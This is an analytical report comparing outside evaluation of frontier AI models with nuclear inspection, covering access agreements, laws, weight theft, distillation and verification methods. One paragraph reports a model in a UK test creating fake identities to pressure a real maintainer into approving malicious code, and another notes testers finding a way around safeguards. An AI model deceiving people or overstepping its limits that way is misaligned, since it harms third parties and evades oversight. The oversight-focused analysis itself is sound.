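The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. It is not a regulator, and developers give it access voluntarily. When it set out its approach in 2024, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It would publish only some results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. Its public reports can therefore omit information for the government's reasons as well as the company's.

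In return, the UK AI Security Institute has had more access than most private evaluators. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They also received internal documents and the scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The testers found one way around the safeguards serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of them.

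Government staff can hold security clearances and know things about weapons that METR's staff do not. But a government is a less neutral recipient of secrets than a nonprofit. A company that shows a government institute how to defeat the company's safeguards has to trust the rest of that government not to use the knowledge, much as Iran would have to trust the governments on the IAEA's Board.

A model being tested may affect people outside the test. During a UK institute test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. IAEA inspectors don't face this risk when they weigh a cylinder. AI developers therefore have some reason to ask how evaluators will contain a model, as well as how they will protect confidential information about it.

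### What the law requires

American state laws mostly require developers to publish information, and allow them to redact it. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand access.

| Law | What it requires | What it does for secrets |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws |
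| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Follows California's approach closely |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | Puts an outside auditor between the company and the public |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers give the European Commission documents and, if it asks, access to the model | Binds officials and their experts to confidentiality |

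California's law requires a developer to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the stated reason was true. The law requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it doesn't require them to use any.

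New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the act, which would have given state officials the safety plan with redactions only where federal law required them. Like the IAEA's rule for its Board, this version would have let officials see more than the public. Amendments then brought the act closer to California's.

The Illinois law is the first state law to require independent audits of these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much it achieves will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. An auditor who sees only documents selected by the company could confirm that the company followed its own procedures and still miss a fault in the model.

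Article 92 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to an inspection right. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate Europe-wide risks, or to check compliance if the developer's documents are not enough to show it. It can ask for access through the ordinary interface or by other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

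Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets and source code, and requires authorities to request only what is strictly necessary. The IAEA works under a very similar limit. The act's access provision does not mention model weights, though "further appropriate technical means" could plausibly cover tests on them. An evaluator such as METR has no right of its own under these provisions unless the Commission appoints it.

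### Access that a company can take back

Except where the EU's powers apply, evaluators mostly work under agreements that the developer signs voluntarily. The terms of these agreements vary widely, even when the two parties are the same.

| METR's work on Anthropic, 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September | Information from Anthropic and a few tests | Could review and edit a summary, which METR then approved |
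| Misalignment risk, published on 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Pace of AI research, published on 5 November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic did not use its October veto over publication or redact anything. They made minor changes after the company commented, but kept their conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because an evaluator may soften a criticism to avoid a dispute.

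Anthropic has since given up its right to veto what a new team of evaluators publishes, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. On 15 October, the company announced that the team, six METR staff, would have access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company can still require some redactions.

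Critics doubt that any such team can be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the November assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict of interest to review the person's work.

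Disclosure addresses one employee's conflict of interest, but METR has a larger one as an organisation. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An IAEA inspector can also lose access, but the agency can propose a replacement and refer repeated refusals to its Board.

Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. It could tell the public that the check had not happened, but it had no right to insist on finishing it. The closest nuclear parallel is the position of the inspectors who relied on cameras that Iran removed in 2022, which Iran's safeguards agreement did not require. Most AI evaluators have only this kind of voluntary access, without the compulsory inspections that nuclear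 inspectors also have.

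## Model weights as both the secret and the danger

An IAEA inspector can weigh a cylinder of enriched uranium without learning how the centrifuges work. The uranium could be used in a bomb but is hardly a secret, and the centrifuges, whose design is secret, can stay behind a panel. AI evaluators can't separate the danger from the secret so easily, because a model's weights contain the dangerous abilities they are looking for and are also what the developer most needs to keep from leaking.

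Developers can therefore argue that inspecting a model risks spreading its weights, which are what make it dangerous. The strength of that argument depends on how weights leak, which differs from how anything leaves a nuclear plant.

### Weights compared with nuclear secrets

| | Enriched uranium | Centrifuge design | Warhead | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is dangerous | A bomb needs it | It shows how to enrich uranium | It can explode, and its design would help others build one | Whoever runs them has the model's abilities |
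| How secret it is | Hardly, apart from amounts and locations | Very | Very | Very, unless the developer releases them |
| Copying | Impossible | Possible from drawings, photographs or memory | Impossible just by looking, though measurements can reveal the design | Exact and quick |
| Counting | Inspectors weigh and measure it | Meaningless | Inspectors can count and seal warheads | The owner can count only the copies it knows about |
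| Detecting a loss | The books don't balance | Nothing goes missing | A warhead goes missing | Nothing goes missing |
| Recovery after theft | Police can seize it | Impossible | Police can seize the warhead but not the knowledge | Nobody can be sure of finding every copy |
| Value of a fragment | Roughly in proportion to its mass | One good drawing could save years | A part may still contain plutonium or uranium | Probably little |

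Nuclear monitoring has long concentrated on the production of uranium and plutonium, partly because the final assembly of a weapon is hard to observe, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). This monitoring works because stolen material leaves a gap in the plant's accounts. Copying a set of model weights leaves no such gap, because the developer still has every copy it had before.

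The developer has to catch the copying as it happens or wait for a stolen copy to turn up. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden marks that would let an owner recognise its weights after a theft, and found them cheap and effective. The marks could help identify the source of a leak, but they can't undo it. Police who seize a disk of stolen weights can't tell whether the thief made another copy, so they can't be sure they have removed the danger, as they could after recovering a stolen cylinder of nuclear material.

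Weights have one security advantage over a centrifuge because nobody can memorize them by looking. An inspector may remember the height of a rotor casing, but just reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Protecting the weights therefore mostly means controlling the computers that hold them and the ways data can leave.

Some researchers would rather monitor AI chips, which are physical and countable like uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Once anyone can download a model, a register of the chips that trained it does little to control who uses it.

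### How long a copy takes

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. Over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second, copying it takes:

10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

At one megabyte per second, it takes:

10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

Seventeen minutes may be too short for anyone to respond, but twelve days gives a security team a reasonable chance. Brown and colleagues found that weights can be made much smaller with little loss of performance, so these times are upper limits.

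Developers can make model weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Anthropic has had such limits since 2025, and an unusually large flow can alert its security systems, which can then block it. The company expects eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to copy the weights out before someone noticed.

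If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than that, however they got in, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. That is 1% of a one-terabyte model, and Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. By contrast, someone who stole 1% of the uranium for a bomb would be slightly closer to building one.

A thief could still collect the pieces over time. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be valuable by the time the leak is complete. A uranium thief does not face this time limit, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

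*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit on data leaving the secure areas that hold the most sensitive models. The limit is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails, but it also restricts legitimate use. If each reply reaches its user at 200 bytes per second, a limit of one megabyte per second lets the model answer 5,000 people at once, far fewer than a large developer serves. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

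None of this stops an insider from walking out with a disk, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a thumb. A developer needs guards, searches and rules such as Anthropic's two-person approval to protect against that.

### What a data limit doesn't protect

A 50,000-word notebook on how to train a model takes up about 300 kilobytes. Someone could send it out in a third of a second at one megabyte per second, and an employee could simply memorize the main ideas. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats research ideas and weights as the two main kinds of sensitive AI information. The ideas are much more like a centrifuge design than the weights are.

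Such ideas can leak while the weights stay safe. In 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's products and technologies, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The hacker is not believed to have reached training data or algorithms. OpenAI disclosed the breach to its staff and board but not to the public.

For the same reason, an evaluator who reads research documents may be a bigger risk to a company's secrets than one who runs tests on its weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Most of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment was this kind of know-how, such as estimates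 of algorithmic progress.

A data limit also can't block a model's answers, because customers pay for them. A rival can collect those answers and use them to train another model, a technique called distillation. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model that scored under 1% on a test of school mathematics. Training it on ordinary questions and answers raised its score to about 3%, while training it on worked solutions from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raised its score to between 52% and 55%.

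On a harder test, the small model scored between 12% and 16% after training on the same worked solutions, compared with 11% after training on ordinary questions and answers. Distillation clearly passed on the easier skill, but much less of the harder one. Part of the large gain may also have come from the model simply learning to write out its working.

The amount of data is small. Models process text in tokens, which average about four letters of English, so a billion tokens fill roughly four gigabytes, or 0.4% of the terabyte in the example.

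### The American accusation

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

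The advisory has at least one error in its dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among them, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025. The error is a reason for caution about the advisory's details, though it doesn't disprove the campaign.

How much distillation matters is harder to establish than whether it happens. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, quotes an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's account supports tighter restrictions and the other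 gives Chinese engineers more credit.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become mainstream in Chinese industry. It also reported that the technique can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. That fits the uneven gains in the small-model experiment, but neither source measures how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation.

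Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. It isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had also distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

The volume of output that evaluators collect adds little to this problem. An evaluator who asks 50,000 questions and gets 1,000 tokens in reply to each collects 50 million tokens. But even a small collection can be useful for training another model. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to build a set of 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model.

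A model's full reasoning needs more protection than its final answers, because a student model generally learns more from the reasoning. A developer therefore has some reason to let evaluators read the raw reasoning on the developer's computers but not take copies away.

Measures against distillation could also mislead evaluators. The three agencies advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' replies subtly. An independent researcher who sends thousands of systematic questions from a new account could easily look like a distiller, receive altered replies and reach the wrong conclusion about the model. Companies could avoid this by giving evaluators registered accounts, but evaluators could then no longer test a model without the company knowing.

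### Whether inspection spreads the danger

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that badly designed verification could itself compromise sensitive information. Applied to weights, the argument against inspection runs like this:

1. Anyone who obtains the weights can use the model without its safeguards.
2. Evaluators need a copy of the weights, or access that would let them make one.
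3. Each group of evaluators adds substantially to the risk of a leak.
4. A leak would give people something dangerous that they couldn't soon get elsewhere, and nobody could reverse it.

If all four are true, inspecting a dangerous model is a form of proliferation.

There is good evidence that a model's safeguards can be weakened. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so it isn't always necessary to hold the weights to do this. A thief with a very large model would also need expensive computers to run it.

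The claim that evaluators need a copy of the weights is much weaker. Charnock and colleagues describe ways to run white-box tests through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators can also work at the company's offices under escort, much as IAEA inspectors can read sensitive drawings at a plant. An evaluator may still be able to work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to different words, but this reveals far less than a copy of the model would.

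In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within two weeks someone had posted them online. The leak is a strong argument against distributing copies, but it has little bearing on access for an evaluator who works on Meta's computers.

Evaluators who work on the developer's computers have to trust that the company has loaded the right model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list this among the main difficulties, along with making the evaluation secure for both sides. Giving evaluators their own copy wouldn't solve the problem, since a dishonest company could hand over the wrong weights.

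The added insider risk depends on how many people already have access. Suppose 200 employees can reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.98%

Six evaluators with the same access and reliability as employees would raise the risk of a leak to 2.04%. If each were ten times as likely as an employee to leak the weights, the risk would be about 2.6%. That increase is a good reason to vet evaluators and restrict what they can copy, but the company's own staff would still account for most of the risk. That would change if only five employees had access, or if the evaluators kept a copy on their own, weaker servers.

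These probabilities are invented, and experience does little to help us replace them, because a thief can copy weights without removing the originals and a company may keep quiet about a breach, as OpenAI did in 2023.

### What openly released weights change

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Inspecting those models can't spread them any further, so secrecy is no reason to keep evaluators away. Open models also affect the argument about closed ones, since they are not far behind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates the gap at several months, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates it at 6 to 12 months.

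If those estimates hold, a leak would usually give the world a model's abilities less than a year early. That doesn't fit well with the warning in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that theft could wipe out "potentially years of technological advantage". Both could be true if a developer's unreleased models are much further ahead than the ones it sells. But a company that relies on such a lead should at least let a trusted evaluator confirm it.

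A few months can still matter a lot. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer may want defenders to fix those flaws before attackers can use it too. Open developers might also decide not to publish a model with dangerous abilities, in which case a leak would release weights that would otherwise have stayed private.

The harm also depends on who gets the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than a rival power stealing it, because terrorists could use it too. A rival with a nearly equal model might gain little from a theft. Developers who object to inspection should therefore say which kind of leak they fear, since an evaluator with ties to a competitor and one with poor computer security pose different risks.

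### Whether secrecy shields the most dangerous models

The more dangerous a model is, the more harm a leak would do, and the stronger its developer's reason to keep outsiders away. The opposing argument is that if that reason always prevails, the most dangerous models will get the least thorough inspections.

Current practice partly supports this worry. Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI takes over AI research, the most advanced models will become more valuable for their developers' own research than for sale. The public might never be able to test such a model, even by chatting with it.

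Gomes makes a related case for open models, arguing that without supervised alternatives, restrictions push people towards unofficial tools and foreign providers, where there is less oversight. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The smuggling shows that determined buyers evade controls on chips, but it is weak evidence about whether closer inspection would make a closed model safer.

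A larger weakness in the case against secrecy is that evaluators can establish less about a model than IAEA inspectors can about uranium. An IAEA detector can show that uranium is enriched to 60%, and another trained inspector can repeat the measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no comparable way to detect an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens. Nobody can read a file of weights and determine whether the model would help make a pathogen. Giving an evaluator access to the weights could therefore increase the risk of a leak without revealing whether the model is dangerous.

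Even so, inspection doesn't have to be very reliable to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, six evaluators as trustworthy as the staff added 0.06 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak. If that added risk is the only downside, inspection is worthwhile when the evaluators have more than a 0.06% chance of preventing another harm as serious as a leak. That threshold is low for a model that its own developer considers dangerous, but it would be much higher if the evaluators needed their own copy.

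Good security can also make inspection easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in a highly secure data centre and monitoring it closely, because inspectors can't monitor copies they don't know about. The IAEA has a similar interest in a state keeping its plutonium in one well-guarded store, provided inspectors can get in.

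## Inspecting AI systems without exposing their secrets

If a developer keeps its model weights in one secure data centre, evaluators have to examine them there, whether in person, over a remote connection, or through a machine that answers only agreed questions. Human evaluators are available now, but they leave with whatever they remember. The machines would reveal much less, but most are still at the research stage.

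| Method | What the inspector learns | What the developer still risks | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators on the premises | Much of what the company's own staff know | Know-how that evaluators remember | In use |
| Logged remote access to a model's internals | How the model works inside, and how it behaves after further training | Slow copying, and clues to the model's design | Needs only ordinary server software |
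| Secure enclave, hardware that runs code its owner cannot read | The result of an agreed test | A flaw in the chip | On sale, but perhaps too weak against a hostile state |
| Commitment to records, with spot checks | Whether the checked records are consistent | A leak from the hardware that re-runs them | Research |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular model gave a particular answer | Usually the model's architecture | Working prototype, costly to run |
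| Jointly trusted data centre | The result of any test both sides accept | A hidden flaw in a building full of its secrets | Proposal |

### Evaluators on the premises

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The six METR staff who moved into Anthropic's offices in October are there under this commitment.

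*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

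These terms are much better for the public than those of METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. If the categories are fixed beforehand, a company can't wait until a fact proves embarrassing to decide that it is sensitive.

The developer's main remaining risk is that an evaluator will leak information. METR (2026) describes how it tries to prevent this. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which company made it. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. METR warns staff that even denying they have access to a model can reveal something, and that they should not bet on prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. It also keeps a log of slips and near misses. None of this would stop a former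 evaluator from joining a rival company and using what they remember, a problem the IAEA also has with retired inspectors.

How much information secrecy keeps from the public depends on the question being studied. In METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, the evaluators studied whether the companies' own AI agents might misbehave. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, when the question was how fast Anthropic's research was moving, the public version omitted most of the best evidence. An evaluator can describe an agent's misbehaviour without explaining how to train the agent, but evidence about the speed of research consists largely of information about methods.

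### Remote access and enclaves

When an evaluator connects remotely to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can log every request and cap how much data leaves. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer computes 10,000 numbers of two bytes for every token. Its internal activations then take up:

100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 megabytes per token

Under a cap of 10 gigabytes, the evaluator could take away the activations for only 5,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, so most of the analysis would have to run on the developer's servers. The log would help the developer notice attempts to reconstruct the model, but it would also show the developer every test, and the developer could then train its next model to do well on them.

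Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's. An enclave encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest using enclaves for model evaluations, with code that both sides approve. The developer would load its weights, the evaluator would load the test questions, and the enclave would release only the score. This would suit a test of nuclear knowledge, where the government's questions may be as secret as the company's weights. Both sides would have to read the program closely, because a test that leaked one weight with each answer would gradually reveal the model.

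Nvidia already offers this feature on its AI chips, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues also warn that if one side controls a chip's designer or manufacturer, the other side has to consider whether the chip has a back door.

### A spot check, step by step

Testing a finished model can't show whether its developer followed a rule about training, for example a ban on certain data. The training record can, but it also contains most of the company's methods. One way to check it without reading it would work like this:

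1. During training, the developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals, dividing the run into 1,000 segments. It also keeps the data and code for each segment.
2. The developer computes a hash of the record and gives it to the inspector. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, but the inspector can't work out the record from it. The developer has now committed to one version of the record without showing it.
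3. The inspector picks 100 segments at random.
4. The developer loads those segments into hardware that both sides trust. The hardware confirms that they match the hash, re-runs each one from its saved starting point and compares the result with the next saved state.
5. For each segment, the inspector sees only "match" or "mismatch".

The order matters. If the developer knew the inspector's choices before handing over the hash, it could falsify only the other 900 segments.

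Suppose the developer has falsified 10 segments. The chance that the inspector picks at least one of them is:

1 − (900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991) ≈ 65%

Checking 260 segments would raise this to about 95%, but re-running even 100 takes a tenth of the computation used in the original training. If the developer trained the model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need 100 days to re-run those 100 segments.

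Shorter segments greatly reduce the computation needed for the check. If the developer divides the same run into 100,000 segments and falsifies 1% of them, an inspector who checks 100 still has a 63% chance of catching at least one false segment. The trusted cluster would finish in a day. But shorter segments require more storage. If each saved state takes up a terabyte, the developer has to keep 100,000 terabytes instead of 1,000.

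An honest developer might still fail the check, because chips can round numbers slightly differently and a re-run may not reproduce the saved state exactly. If the inspector tolerates small differences, a dishonest developer can try to keep the discrepancies from its cheating within the allowed range. Baker and colleagues list further research problems, including how to detect code and data designed to defeat a partial re-run.

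The record might also be genuine but incomplete. The developer could do its forbidden training separately and never record it. Both verification studies therefore propose accounting for computing time, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium:

unaccounted chip-hours = (chips × hours) − chip-hours matched to verified work

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can match 6.9 million of them to verified work, 300,000 are unaccounted for. That is too few for a forbidden training run that needs a million, but at that rate the developer would have 1.2 million after four months. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the gaps over time and across sites, and they would still miss any data centre they didn't know about.

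### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof could show which model an evaluator is testing without relying on trusted hardware. The developer commits to a set of weights, then supplies an answer along with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the developer could not secretly swap in a safer model for the test.

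Until recently this was far too slow. Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir (2026) wrote in March, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, that existing systems could need hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype its researchers developed with outside cryptographers. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, it generated proofs at 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about nine seconds. This is a large advance, even though Maverick's proofs are easier to generate because the model uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

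Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it. Proving every answer would be impractical, but an inspector could demand proofs for a random sample after the developer has given its answers. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add less than 10% to the computing needed. If the developer had used a substitute model for one answer in 100, an inspector who demanded 1,000 proofs would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing the substitution.

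Zero-knowledge methods have generally hidden a model's weights but revealed its architecture, such as the number and type of its layers, because whoever checks a proof needs to know what calculation it covers. *NANOZK*, for example, generates a separate proof for each layer, so the checker could presumably count them. This is a drawback for a developer that keeps its architecture secret, as Anthropic does even in METR's reports. The Maverick test did not risk exposing such a secret, since anyone can download that model.

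When the checker may hold the weights, other methods need less computation. *TOPLOC* takes a compact fingerprint of a model's activations. In the paper's own tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. *VeriLLM* (2025) combines commitments with re-running, and checks answers with about 1% of the computation needed to produce them. These methods would suit open models, or a closed model inside an enclave.

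### What is ready now

Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras. They thought that one kind of secure processor, which sits beside an AI chip and checks its activity against what the owner has declared, could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. A simpler method would restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that they could run models for users but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. Most of the other methods in their survey needed years of research.

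Their estimates date from late 2024, and FlashProve shows how quickly such judgments can go out of date. Jointly trusted data centres look harder because the difficulty is only partly technical. Scher and Thiergart call them "a tall order". Each side would worry about every machine in the same way as it would about the instruments for measuring warheads. Baker and colleagues propose starting with small clusters that both sides can physically guard.

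They identify six largely independent ways to verify an agreement:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors. The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, though how much assurance depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

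Using several methods helps a lot if they are independent. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance. But a government that frightens whistleblowers into silence would probably also coach its scientists before their interviews, so whistleblowing and interviews could easily fail together.

### Amodei's proposed law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines American legislation that would include embedded evaluators. It would also cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of development. The outside auditor could be a federal agency or a third party with a government licence, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

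Auditors would also simulate cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its weights. Their work would help reduce the risk of theft, which developers usually cite as a reason to limit outside access.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable.

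Inspectors could check the 14-day wait without learning much. Anthropic could give an evaluator a hash of the finished weights on the day training ends. If the company's logs show that researchers first used those weights at least 14 days later, it has kept the rule. Handing over the hash late would only lengthen the wait. The evaluator would still need to know that the logs were complete, and access to staff and internal systems would help with that.

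Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak for the current arrangement because bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR has only Anthropic's permission. A law requiring companies to admit licensed evaluators could fix that.

A licence could also settle how to vet evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. A licensing body could add security checks and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival developer. A company might reasonably be allowed to reject an individual evaluator, as a state can reject an IAEA inspector, provided the licensing body could step in if the company kept rejecting qualified people.

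### Inspecting a rival state

Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's experts employee-like access to its best laboratories. The experts would learn how to build the models, which is what each government most wants to keep from the other. In his September essay, Amodei calls for coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", but recognises how hard it would be to verify their compliance.

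*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would begin with allied countries' AI safety institutes and later try out inspections of data centres. The agency could use a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

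States would join because only those with approved regulations could import advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain involve just one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That gives the exporting countries a lot of leverage for now. They would have much less leverage over a state that could make its own chips or smuggle them in. Other countries would probably also complain, as they do about the NPT, that the states enforcing the rules had written them to suit themselves.

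The agency would also need inspectors who understood how advanced AI systems are trained but had no loyalty to a company or government with a stake in the result. Many people with that knowledge work for the developers. The agency could rely on them less if machines took the sensitive measurements. Rival states would therefore need these automated methods most, but they are also the methods that most need further research. Until they are ready, rival states could agree to let inspectors count chips and monitor facility entrances.

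Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a serious violation, or as a procedural violation in itself. The second option is safer because innocent states also refuse inspections.

### Cost, capture and false assurance

Cost is a serious objection to proofs and re-runs, but sampling can reduce that cost considerably, and few companies would have to pay it. Belfield argued in 2024 that only a handful could afford frontier training, and that checking them would cost little compared with the training itself. Companies now release models more often, so there would be more inspections than Belfield expected. Developers may mind the delay more than the cost. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a 100-day re-run would be far worse.

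Critics also fear that evaluators will end up serving the companies they inspect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that the company proposing the rules is currently winning the race. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to accountants' standard of independence. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff.

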